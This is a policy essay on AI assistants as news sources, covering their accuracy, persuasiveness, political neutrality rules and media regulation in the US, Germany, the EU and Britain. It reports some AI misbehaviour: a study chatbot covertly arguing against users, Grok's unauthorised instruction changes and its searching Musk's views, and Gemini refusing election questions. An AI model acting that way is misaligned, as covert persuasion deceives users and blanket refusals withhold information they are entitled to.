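Suppose a British viewer asks an assistant whether she needs a television licence to watch films on Netflix. As of early December 2026, the correct answer is no, although the government may change the rule from 2028.

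The company has already trained a language model on a very large collection of text and adjusted it using examples and ratings of good answers. It chose the text and wrote the guidance for the raters. Publishers had a small influence, because they can block the company's software or sell it their archives. The model's information on licence rules may be a year old, and its answers may lean politically. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) cites several studies that found a left-leaning bias in systems such as ChatGPT. Appel notes that bias can enter through the data, the fine-tuning, the ratings or the live filters, so the source of a particular bias is hard to identify.

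When the viewer sends her question, the company adds system instructions, which users normally don't see. These may set the tone, give the date and tell the model how to handle political controversy. The company can change them for every user within minutes. In May 2025 Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without permission.

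The assistant then usually searches the web. Its software determines whether to search and which words to use, and a search engine selects the pages. A search for the current licence rules may bring up an official page, while one for Netflix and the licence fee may bring up November's newspaper reports about 2028. Google restricts AI summaries for queries about the latest news in Britain and shows links to articles instead, according to the Reuters Institute.

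The model builds its answer from a few of the pages it has retrieved. The selection depends on the model's training and the order of the search results rather than on an editor, and even the company may be unable to explain a particular choice. If the model relies on a report about the plan for 2028, the viewer may conclude that she already has to pay.

An AI assistant writes its answer a few letters or a word at a time, with some randomness, so two people may get different answers to the same question. Filters can also block an answer before it appears. Appel points out that people can often see when a social media platform has removed a post, whereas an assistant's moderation is mostly invisible. An assistant also usually gives one answer, rather than a page of results to compare as a search engine does.

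Finally, the user decides whether to open a source. In 27 markets, 4 percent of people told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through to the original from a chatbot, compared with 19 percent from search engines and 17 percent from social media. But those percentages include people who never use chatbots for news, and only 9 percent do, so a little under half of those users say they always or often click through. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) gives a lower figure of one in four ChatGPT users. Both figures are self-reported and probably too high.

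At a television station, one editor could be held responsible for nearly all of these decisions. An AI company makes its biggest decisions, about training and instructions, before it knows what users will ask, and software makes most of the others in a few seconds.

### How accurate the answers are

In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised the largest test of AI assistants on news, with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. heise online's *European Broadcasting Union* reports that the study put 30 core questions about current events to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists judged more than 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact, according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*.

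The EBU (2025) reported at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, a figure that includes faults other than false statements. Poor sourcing, such as a missing or wrong attribution, was the most common problem and affected 31 percent. Major inaccuracies, including invented and outdated details, affected 20 percent. Gemini did far worse than the others, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35 percent.

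Nobody graded newspaper articles or ordinary search results by the same standard, so the study can't show whether people who use assistants end up worse informed. The judges worked for organisations that compete with the assistants for audiences, so their judgements about context deserve more caution than their findings of factual error, which anyone can check.

In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in its campaign for rules on AI companies, as Advanced Television reports in *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The EBU wants to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a page from Germany's international broadcaster DW. OpenAI and Google have replaced their models since the study, so the current error rate could be much lower.

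For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a more recent test, fact-checkers at the British charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of them. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about sensitive subjects such as asylum support. But some presented outdated policies as current, or described a rule from one of Britain's four nations as if it applied in all of them. An assistant could easily give an outdated answer to the licence-fee question. In *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, Jordaan (2026) describes similar results elsewhere, with chatbots getting facts right but failing on context and judgement.

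### How much assistants persuade

Errors matter more if people believe them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and rated it again. Elite debaters, who had helped choose the policies and prepared for hours, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

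AI persuaded people mainly by giving them more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinion moved, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People whose partners made a larger share of false claims were about as likely as others to think their partner had made things up.

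After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

Unlike people who use an assistant for recipes and homework, these participants had agreed to talk with someone about a policy, typically for 14 minutes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation. Velez and his co-authors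 conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an open argument.

This is the best evidence so far about everyday use, and it suggests that a secret campaign through an assistant would be a poor investment. But one point can matter in a close election. Fox News's better channel positions moved the presidential vote by less than that, although an opinion about one policy is easier to move than a vote. The experimental chatbot also argued against whatever each user believed, so it pushed some people one way and some the other, whereas a company that wanted to influence an election would push everyone in the same direction.

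Karthik Tadepalli argues in the LessWrong essay *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that the large persuasive effects found in studies of AI have not appeared in real politics. This is a fair challenge to anyone who expects chatbots to decide elections. But outsiders can see television advertisements and can't see private conversations with an assistant, so failing to find persuasion is weaker evidence of its absence for assistants than for television.

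### Six points of comparison

| | Broadcasting | AI assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Few frequencies | No physical limit on how many can operate |
| Dominant suppliers | Three networks in the United States, one broadcaster in Britain until 1955 | One clear leader and several growing rivals |
| Message | The same programme for everyone | A private answer for each user |
| Public record | Anyone can record it | The company holds it |
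| Speaker | A named presenter and licence holder | A company, whose staff did not write the words |
| Jurisdiction | The country that issues the licence | Mainly the company's home country |

The scarcity argument for regulating broadcasters does not apply to AI assistants. Anyone who can rent enough computers can run a model that its maker has published for download. Building a leading model is very expensive, but so is starting a national newspaper, and in 1974 the US Supreme Court did not accept that expense as a reason to make newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticized.

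Concentration is a better argument for regulation, though it is weaker than it was for television. *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026) found that 51 percent of people in six countries use a generative AI system weekly and 34 percent use ChatGPT, so one company reaches about two-thirds of weekly users. But those users have about two systems on average and can switch between them in seconds. Few people depend on an assistant for news as most Americans once depended on three networks. If many people come to depend on one, a company that left a newspaper out of its answers would have much the same power as a cable operator that dropped a channel.

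The strongest reason for some public oversight of AI assistants is that they are harder to check than broadcasters were. In 1964 volunteers in Jackson could show what WLBT was doing by recording a week of its programmes. An assistant's output is spread across millions of conversations that its users reasonably expect to stay private. Outsiders can send test questions, as Full Fact did, but a test account lacks the months of remembered conversations that may shape a real user's answers. Italian viewers who disliked the news on RAI after 2001 could see the change and switch channels, whereas someone whose assistant changed in the same way could compare it only with another assistant.

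Broadcasting rules also assumed that listeners knew who was speaking, but an AI assistant's answer may combine a reporter's facts, a company's instructions and a model's phrasing. In a statement quoted by Advanced Television, Luis Jiménez of the EBU complains that AI companies make bylines and editorial principles "invisible to audiences". Telling people a speaker's aim seems to help more than telling them that the speaker is a machine. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 1,500 people in Britain with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive.

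National jurisdiction is also weaker over AI assistants than over broadcasters. Ofcom could take RT off British television by revoking its licence, but an assistant needs no licence to answer questions in Britain. A government can still block or fine the company. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT from operating there for about four weeks, until OpenAI made changes. The company's home government has more influence over it, and other countries' safeguards do not limit that influence. Germany's constitutional protection for broadcasters restrains German politicians but would not stop Washington from pressing an American company to change the answers Germans receive.

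### Another kind of media, or another competitor?

In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) treats AI assistants as the next stage after search engines and social media. All three concentrate control in a few global companies, use algorithms to decide what people see, and bypass the local editors and customs that used to govern public speech. Abiri thinks that talk of an AI revolution distracts governments from these familiar problems. He expects personalised answers to divide people into narrower echo chambers than social media did.

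Abiri wants media institutions that people trust and that deserve that trust, and he sees two obstacles. Companies earn money from engagement whether or not it benefits the public, and global companies know little about the communities they serve. He argues that the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems by risk, addresses neither, and he prefers the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. He also suggests changing the companies' legal immunity, increasing competition, imposing duties of loyalty to users, and involving local civil society in decisions about content.

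His account fits the structure of the industry better than it fits the evidence about trust. Simon found that 75 percent of people who use AI for factual questions already trust the answers. If the answers are less reliable than this trust implies, making people trust assistants more would do harm. Regulators would do better to focus on whether assistants deserve the trust they have.

Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, concludes from the history of regulation that governments usually overreact to new communications technologies. In his view, chatbots compete with each other and with newspapers, search engines and every other source, and this competition can correct much of the misinformation, bias and harmful content. He therefore opposes licences, mandatory bans on content, official control of training data, and duties to respond to every complaint.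 He accepts regulation where competition fails, especially on privacy and copyright, and supports well-designed rules on transparency, audits and tracing AI-generated content. He would have courts impose liability only for demonstrated harm, after weighing the cost of preventing it.

Zhang has good reasons, based on the American record, to oppose licences and vague duties of balance. But competition corrects errors only if users notice them and go elsewhere. In Simon's survey, 64 percent said they used AI because it was faster and easier, and 21 percent because it was more reliable than other sources. Hackenburg's participants mostly failed to notice false claims, even while talking to the source of those claims. Competition can therefore make assistants faster and more pleasant without making them more accurate.

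Zhang's remedy would work better if independent tests showed users which assistants were wrong, much as crash tests show how safe cars are. Appel recommends something close to this, based on experience with social media, including audits and access for outside researchers. She warns that researchers have struggled to get and keep access to social media companies' data, and she would give them legal protection for legitimate work. Zhang and Abiri could both accept such audits, but companies could end them if the programme were voluntary.

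## Political neutrality rules for AI assistants

American politicians have tried to make AI assistants neutral before there is agreement on how to test neutrality. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had allegedly ranked Donald Trump last among the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey called this a "straightforward historical question" and threatened the companies with a claim for deceptive business practices. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* reports that he demanded "all documents" about suppressing any input to produce a curated response. That could cover almost everything a company has written about training its models.

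The ranking was an opinion, and the law was against Bailey. The Supreme Court had ruled unanimously in 2024 that officials may not use legal threats to make private companies suppress speech. Bailey had been a lead plaintiff in a suit accusing the Biden administration of pressing social networks to remove posts. But OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft did not defend their chatbots when Platformer asked them to comment. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told the newsletter that the formal rule matters little if companies have political reasons to appease officials.

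### Neutrality as a condition of sale

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It lists ideas his administration regards as distortions, including critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism.

In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to collect documents such as model cards, which are short descriptions of how a company built and tested a model. In June 2026 the government proposed a standard contract clause, quoted by TechFreedom, that would require a model to be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" and to give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity.

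Executive Order 14365, of December 11, 2025, targeted state AI laws. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 that July to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing those laws, so Trump looked for other ways to block them. He gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC polices advertising and is separate from the FCC, which regulates broadcasting. It published a proposal on July 1, 2026, almost four months late, after a 2–0 vote.

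### How a slant becomes a deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive business practices. The FTC has to show that a company's statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's choices. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's summary, and the comments that other groups filed show how the FTC applies this to assistants:

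1. AI companies promise accuracy, either openly or by implication. The FTC cites advertisements that call Grok "truth-seeking" and Claude "safe, accurate, and secure".
2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect an assistant to aim for the best answer to their question.
3. A company that deliberately steers answers towards another goal, without telling users, breaks that promise.
4. The user pays for a service that does not work as advertised, or relies on worse answers.
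5. The company's motive is no defence, even if it was trying to obey a state law.

If a company secretly trains its assistant to leave out studies that find minimum wages reduce employment, then under the FTC's theory it has deceived anyone who asks about minimum wages and expects a straight answer. The FTC exempts errors that come from the limits of the technology, so the company has not deceived anyone if the assistant merely gets a study's results wrong.

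The company could avoid liability by disclosing its aims. The notice would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect, so a line in the terms of service would not suffice. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says the company must make clear that it prioritizes "objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect".

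Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, points out that this theory covers what companies claim about their models, not what the models write. A company may build a left-wing chatbot if it doesn't pretend otherwise. But the FTC also treats the ordinary marketing of an assistant as an implied promise that the assistant has no ideology, so in practice every company has made that promise.

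The evidence for that implied promise is weak. The FTC relies on an article about Anthropic's finding that users checked facts in only 8.7 percent of conversations with Claude, and infers that people overwhelmingly trust the system to serve their own aims. As TechFreedom replies, users may just be busy or lazy. Surveys asking people whether they expect political neutrality would be much better evidence.

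The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) has not taken effect. It still appeared in the Federal Register as a proposal at the end of August, and there was no public report of a final version by early December.

### The quarrel with Colorado

Colorado's original Artificial Intelligence Act required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. It covered disparate impact, where a practice harms one group more than others regardless of intent. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a law that relies on existing civil rights rules. The FTC still objects because the new law may make AI companies liable when customers' use of their products leads to discrimination, according to Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog.

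A developer whose model scores job applicants for an employer might fear a lawsuit and quietly adjust the scores so that fewer applicants from one group fall below the cut-off. The FTC would call this deceptive if the employer expected unadjusted scores.

Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026) answer in *Comments of Free Press*, a submission from a media reform group, that the unadjusted score may be the inaccurate one. They cite a medical algorithm that gave Black patients less funding because they had spent less money early in an illness. The algorithm had treated lack of money as lack of need, so correcting it made it more accurate.

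The FTC's legal argument against the states is also weak. The agency suggests that the FTC Act overrides any state law that requires a company to deceive people. But a company can obey Colorado's law and tell its customers so, which is the disclosure route the FTC offers. Moriarty adds that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, called this kind of argument "an incoherent doctrine" when he represented Virginia in court.

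### The supporters' case

America First Legal, a conservative group founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, asked the FTC to adopt the statement in full. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have programmed their models to treat progressive values as neutral. In a comment quoted in CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*, the group says a reasonable consumer who reads advertisements about usefulness and reliability would not expect that.

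Executive Order 14319 refers to an incident that supports this argument. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures of America's founders and Vikings as people of various races. Google admitted that it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where that made no sense. Most users did not know about this tuning.

Supporters can also cite the studies that found a left-leaning bias in ChatGPT and similar systems. But such a bias can arise by accident, and the FTC's theory covers only a company that steers on purpose.

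### Objections from left and right

The FTC received more than 300 comments, most of them critical. TechFreedom recalls that in 2004 a group asked the FTC to investigate Fox News's slogan, "Fair and Balanced". The FTC's Republican chairman, Timothy Muris, refused because the agency could not have judged the slogan without judging the news behind it. Encyclopedia publishers promised accuracy and impartiality for a century, and the FTC pursued them over sales methods but not over bias.

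The FTC has sued publishers over advertisements whose claims were easy to check. One publisher had advertised a diabetes guide as "scientifically proven" to reverse the disease in 28 days, without any scientific test to support the claim. TechFreedom contrasts such claims with words like "truth-seeking", which nobody can measure and which courts treat as boasting.

This argument works well against a case built on slogans, but TechFreedom goes too far in concluding that the FTC can't police a promise of objectivity without judging what is objective. Suppose a company promises that it never instructs its assistant to favour a party, but its instructions tell the assistant to do just that. The FTC could prove from the company's own files that it lied, without judging any of the assistant's answers.

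*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), which the two digital rights groups submitted jointly with a third, EFF, argues that companies have no unaltered model to distort. People have to decide which answers are better before a model can answer questions well, so every model reflects somebody's choices. The groups also argue that the disclosure route would force a company to confess that it puts ideology above accuracy, which is a belief rather than a fact about a product.

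Jindia and colleagues mainly criticize the proposal as vague, because the FTC never defines an ideological distortion. CyberScoop points out that the proposal also ignores a direct example of an owner influencing his model, Elon Musk's open interventions when Grok's answers displeased him. The FTC mentions Grok only when quoting its advertisement, but its footnotes mention Anthropic, which has clashed with the Trump administration over military uses of its models, more than half a dozen times.

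Members of Congress have objected too. On the day Trump signed the purchasing order, Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, wrote to the heads of the main AI companies urging them to fight it, calling it "factually baseless and patently unconstitutional" (Senator Markey's office, 2025). Part of his evidence was a post in which Grok wrote that xAI had tried to train it to appeal to the right. A chatbot's account of its own training is unreliable, and Markey offered no test showing that the other assistants had no lean. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Michael Lawler, a Republican, argued more narrowly in a comment to the FTC that companies should remain free to prevent discrimination as long as they do not falsify facts.

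### Ways to measure a lean

One method of testing neutrality uses paired prompts. A tester asks an assistant to do the same task for each side of an issue, such as writing one persuasive essay for stricter gun laws and another against them. A person or another model then checks whether the assistant was equally willing to write both essays and whether they are equally detailed and well argued.

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes Anthropic's test of AI models with 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro treated both sides alike in 97 percent of pairs, Grok 4 in 96 percent, two Claude models in 95 and 94 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89 percent and Meta's Llama 4 in 66 percent. Anthropic makes Claude, and a Claude model graded the responses, although Anthropic reports broadly similar results when a rival's model did the grading. The companies have since replaced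 most of these models.

Testers also count refusals. If an assistant declines 2 of 100 requests from the left and 12 of 100 from the right, the gap suggests a lean. An assistant that declines 40 from each side scores perfectly on evenness but is much less useful to everyone, like a station that met the fairness doctrine by playing music instead of discussing politics.

A third method is to ask people whether they see political slant in the models' answers. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 Americans on the answers 24 models gave to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent and people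 saw less slant.

Both studies can be right despite their apparent conflict. An assistant may help either side equally well with an essay and still lean left when a user asks whether a policy is a good idea.

No test can settle what neutral means, because every test depends on a definition of it. Tests that use paired prompts define neutrality as equal treatment. That works for gun laws, but it would reward an assistant for arguing equally well that the 2020 American election was and was not stolen. User ratings count an answer as neutral when the raters see no slant, but the health care answer that meets this standard would differ between Britain and the United States, and between 1990 and today. A third possibility is to follow the evidence, but then somebody has to decide what the evidence shows. The proposed contract clause requires both neutrality and accuracy without specifying which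 takes priority when they conflict.

### What broadcasting suggests

The FTC's standard is at least as vague as the old duty to air contrasting views. The agency concedes in a footnote that the exact line between what is and isn't bias "may be difficult to draw". The enforcer is also political. Trump removed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and the proposal carries out his order. As Jindia and colleagues point out, Ferguson himself wrote in 2024 that Congress had not given the FTC power "to regulate AI standing alone".

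A complaint of bias would be easy to produce, because assistants' answers vary and anyone can keep asking. If one answer in a thousand has a clear slant, someone who asks 700 questions has about an even chance of finding one, and someone who asks 3,000 has a 95 percent chance. With millions of users, embarrassing screenshots are certain. A White House could repeat the organised complaints of the 1960s with only a few volunteers.

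Companies facing such complaints would probably make their assistants avoid politics. In 2024, even without a neutrality rule, Google stopped Gemini from answering many questions about elections, including simple factual ones. Similarly, television talk shows cut their interviews with candidates in 2026 after the FCC's notice. Refusing is safer for an assistant than for a broadcaster, because each user sees only their own conversations and nobody sees what was withheld across all of them.

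### Where the comparison fails

Regulators can test an assistant far more thoroughly than they could test a station. The FCC needed 20 months to clear KREM-TV in the 1970s. A tester can put thousands of paired prompts to an assistant in a day, repeat them after every update and publish the results. A screenshot of one answer is then much weaker evidence, because the company can show how the assistant answered the same question the other 999 times. The regulator would still have to choose the questions, but if it fixed them and the passing score in advance, a company would know whether it had complied, which station owners never knew.

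Balance also costs less for an AI assistant than for a broadcaster. A station that had to give an hour of airtime for a reply lost an hour it could have sold, while an assistant can add a paragraph in seconds. AI companies therefore have less economic reason to avoid controversial subjects, although the fear of legal action remains.

The penalties also differ. An assistant needs no licence, so no official can take ChatGPT off the market by refusing to renew one. The FTC's policy statement would not have the force of law, so the agency would have to bring a case and prove it. A first case of deception usually ends in an order to stop, with fines if the company disobeys. A small developer might still give in to avoid the cost of an investigation.

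Neutrality conditions on the AI a government buys are more defensible than a neutrality rule for all AI assistants. A government has to choose which tools its staff use, and may reasonably want tools that don't promote a political side. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that the purchasing order may well be lawful for models the government buys, but they oppose the FTC's attempt to apply the order's ideas to the private market.

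Markey worries that a condition on government contracts will change the AI that everyone else gets. The contracts are large, with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI each winning a defence contract worth up to $200 million in June and July 2025. Whether the condition affects other users depends on how a company meets it. Writing separate instructions for government customers is cheap, but training a separate model costs much more, so a company that changed its training would probably give every user the government's version.

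### Disclosure or balance

Under a balance duty, someone has to judge whether answers are balanced. In Anthropic's test, Claude Opus 4.1 mentioned opposing views in 46 percent of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 28 percent, yet the two models scored almost the same for even-handedness. Neither rate is obviously right. A voter who asks whether nuclear power is safe probably wants to hear both sides, but a student who asks for the best case against it may not. Requiring opposing views in every answer would make the assistant less useful to that student.

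A disclosure duty does not directly regulate an AI assistant's answers, but it can still affect them, depending on what companies must disclose. The FTC would require companies to say that they put other aims ahead of the user's. Few would publish such a statement, so they would have a reason to remove anything an official might call ideological. The duty would then work much like a balance duty, with the FTC deciding which answers count as unbalanced.

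Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggest that a law could instead require companies to disclose facts, such as the sources of a model's training data and its system instructions. These already exist, so publishing them doesn't oblige a company to take a position on its own bias. In a 2026 study that the groups cite, 89 percent of participants supported some openness about system instructions. Executive Order 14319 also lets a company show its ideological judgements by disclosing those instructions. The groups would wait before requiring benchmark scores, because many current tests don't reliably measure what they are meant to.

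Publishing an AI assistant's instructions can let outsiders see what its developer has changed, as happened with Grok. xAI began publishing Grok's instructions in May 2025, after the "white genocide" answers. When Grok praised Hitler in July, journalists could see that xAI had just told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the line.

Days later, users noticed that a new version of Grok sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The programmer Simon Willison got it to print its instructions and found nothing in them about consulting Musk. The behavior seems to have come from training, and people discovered it only by asking Grok questions and watching its searches.

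## Access, public provision and independent checks for AI assistants

Publishing an assistant's instructions does little to help a newspaper that the assistant leaves out of its answers, or a voter who gets a wrong answer. Governments have begun to write rules that might help them, and most of these rules have a precedent in broadcasting, such as must-carry, the public broadcaster or the press council.

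An invented example makes them easier to compare. Suppose five people are standing for one council seat in a town where all the rules described below apply. A voter asks an assistant who the candidates are and what each would do about the town library. The assistant names three and leaves out two independents. It also says the library will close, but the council dropped that plan in the spring. The local paper reported the change, but the assistant relied on an older page and linked only to a national party's site.

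### Germany's rules for intermediaries

Germany's interstate media treaty covers media intermediaries, meaning search engines, social networks and other services that select and present other people's content. According to *Auch die KI hat ihre Grenzen* in Politik & Kultur, they must name a representative in Germany and publish their criteria for selecting and placing information, and they must not displace journalism. A statute has regulated the details since January 1, 2025 (Etteldorf 2025, *Statute on the regulation of media intermediaries comes into force*).

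On July 14, 2026 the Commission for Licensing and Supervision, which represents Germany's 14 state media authorities, announced that the treaty also covers Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity (Reuters' *German media regulator says Google's AI Overviews subject to German media law*). According to The Decoder's *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law*, the regulators consider the text of an AI answer the company's own content, so the company can't use the legal protection platforms have when they pass on other people's material. They also consider the company an intermediary, because the links beside the answer affect whether people find the sources. The regulators found that Google discriminates by putting its own summaries above the links, especially links to journalism. Their findings against Perplexity concern only missing information and the lack of a German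 representative.

A newspaper writes its own content and may quote whomever it likes, while a search engine presents other people's content and has to treat it evenly. Google now has the duties of both. It is awkward to treat one answer as both kinds of content, but an assistant does both jobs. The law professors Jan Oster and Christoph Busch have recommended a separate legal category for AI search engines.

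The voter would gain little from the transparency duty. She could read how the assistant generally selects sources, but not why it left out her local paper this time. The paper could complain if the assistant regularly left it out without good reason, but one missed article would hardly be grounds for a complaint.

The ruling that answers are the company's own content matters more to the candidates. In May a Munich court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop claiming that a company used fraudulent or dubious business practices, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. A candidate whom an assistant falsely accused of voting to close the library could seek a similar order, but she would first have to find out about the answer, and the election might be over before a court ruled.

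Google disputes the German authorities' jurisdiction and points to regulators elsewhere in the EU, according to heise's *AI Overviews*. Both companies had a month to appeal, and no outcome had been publicly reported by early December.

The German states are considering stricter rules, including mandatory citations and links and plausibility checks of AI answers against reliable sources, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. A plausibility check would have caught the error about the library if the local paper had been on the list of reliable sources. But a government that controlled the list could decide which papers count as reliable. The media authorities belong to no ministry and are more exposed to the industry, because publishers bring many of the complaints and have a commercial interest in regaining the top of the page.

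### ChatGPT as a search engine

The EU's Digital Services Act, the law that Abiri thought suited AI assistants best, puts extra duties on search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search feature had 120.4 million by October 2025, but lawyers disagreed about whether a service that writes answers is a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that the law should look at what the service does for its users. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses, including those to elections, fundamental rights and public security, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

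ChatGPT often answers without searching the web, and it is unclear whether the designation's duties cover those answers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) suggest in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function could count as a "related system" that OpenAI also has to assess. They also note that the act lists media pluralism among the risks, so OpenAI should examine how its choice of sources affects publishers.

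Wrong answers about candidates are an electoral risk. OpenAI could reduce it by having its assistant search official pages before answering, which would give the voter all five names. The act would also let the assistant refuse questions about elections, as Google's Gemini often did in 2024.

The Commission enforces these duties itself, and its members are politicians whom national governments nominate. "Civic discourse", one of the risks it has to police, is about as vague as the American "public interest" standard. Companies under the act still have protections that ABC lacked when the FCC called in its licences. They write their own risk assessments, have no licence to renew, and can challenge fines in court. The Commission could also enforce too little under pressure from the Trump administration, which has attacked the act as censorship of American companies.

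### Britain and the right to withhold

Britain relies on competition law. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Google has strategic market status in search, meaning entrenched power in an important market. This status allows the CMA to write rules for Google alone. Until then, a newspaper that wanted readers from Google had little control over whether Google's AI used its articles.

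The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), imposed on June 3, lets publishers withhold their content, including individual pages, from Google's AI. They can refuse its use in training a model and in grounding, which means feeding a page to the model while it writes an answer. Google may not lower their ranking in ordinary search results for refusing. It must also take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately and to give users a clear way to reach the source. The CMA says Google has nine months to comply and will report every six months for the first year.

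The CMA dropped a proposal that Google publish figures on how often its answers are accurate. It reasoned that AI answers can't always be right, and that nobody could compare Google's figures with its rivals' if only Google had to publish them. It also rejected a special complaints process for misattributed articles because, with billions of pages in Google's index, the number of complaints might be unmanageable. Both are sensible objections to a rule for one company, but tests that covered every assistant would answer the first, about accuracy figures, because their results could be compared.

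A second rule, the CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), followed on June 17. It makes Google rank ordinary results, including those inside AI answers, by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. The CMA declined to define "objective", which it thought clear enough. Like the FCC's refusal to say how much balance was enough, this leaves the company unsure what complies, but the rule also contains some tests an official can check. Google may not favour a publisher because it buys advertising or has signed a commercial agreement. Google gets up to six months to find the right place for a new feature before it must judge that feature by the same criteria as rivals' products. The CMA will have to watch this exemption, since Google changes its search page constantly.

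These rules don't apply to ChatGPT. A further proposal would make it easier to switch from Google by adding a screen to the Chrome browser that offers up to 12 search services and is open to AI assistants (Rijo, *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants*, 2026). The CMA was still considering the responses when it published them in late October. KGI (2026), an institute at Georgetown University, had complained in March that the rules then proposed would do little to open distribution or data to competitors. The EU has gone further on data. Under a July 2026 decision, chatbots that search the web can qualify for access to Google's search data, according to Search Engine Journal. Google has sued over the order to share data and services with rivals (ntv, *Google reicht Klage gegen verschärfte KI-Richtlinien ein*, 2026).

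A competition regulator has no reason to care what an answer says about the library, so a politician would find it hard to use the regulator against a critic. Industry is more likely than politicians to capture it. In January 2025 British ministers, who wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, replaced the CMA's chairman with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. His appointment did not stop the CMA from imposing both rules on Google, but a chairman who wanted weaker rules could get them without any change in the law.

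### Must-carry when the product is one answer

Publishers want payment as well as links. In December 2025 the European Commission opened a competition inquiry into whether Google underpays them and imposes unfair terms, as DW reported. The European Publishers Council added a complaint in February 2026 (PYMNTS's *Google Faces EU Antitrust Challenge From Publishers Over AI* (2026)). Nieman Reports' *The Battle Over Using Journalism to Build AI Models is Just Starting* had called for American laws that, like those of Australia and Canada, push platforms to pay for news, and that also cover AI. Meta responded to the Canadian law by blocking news on its services there. A law that requires a company to pay for news but not to carry it gives the company a reason to drop news.

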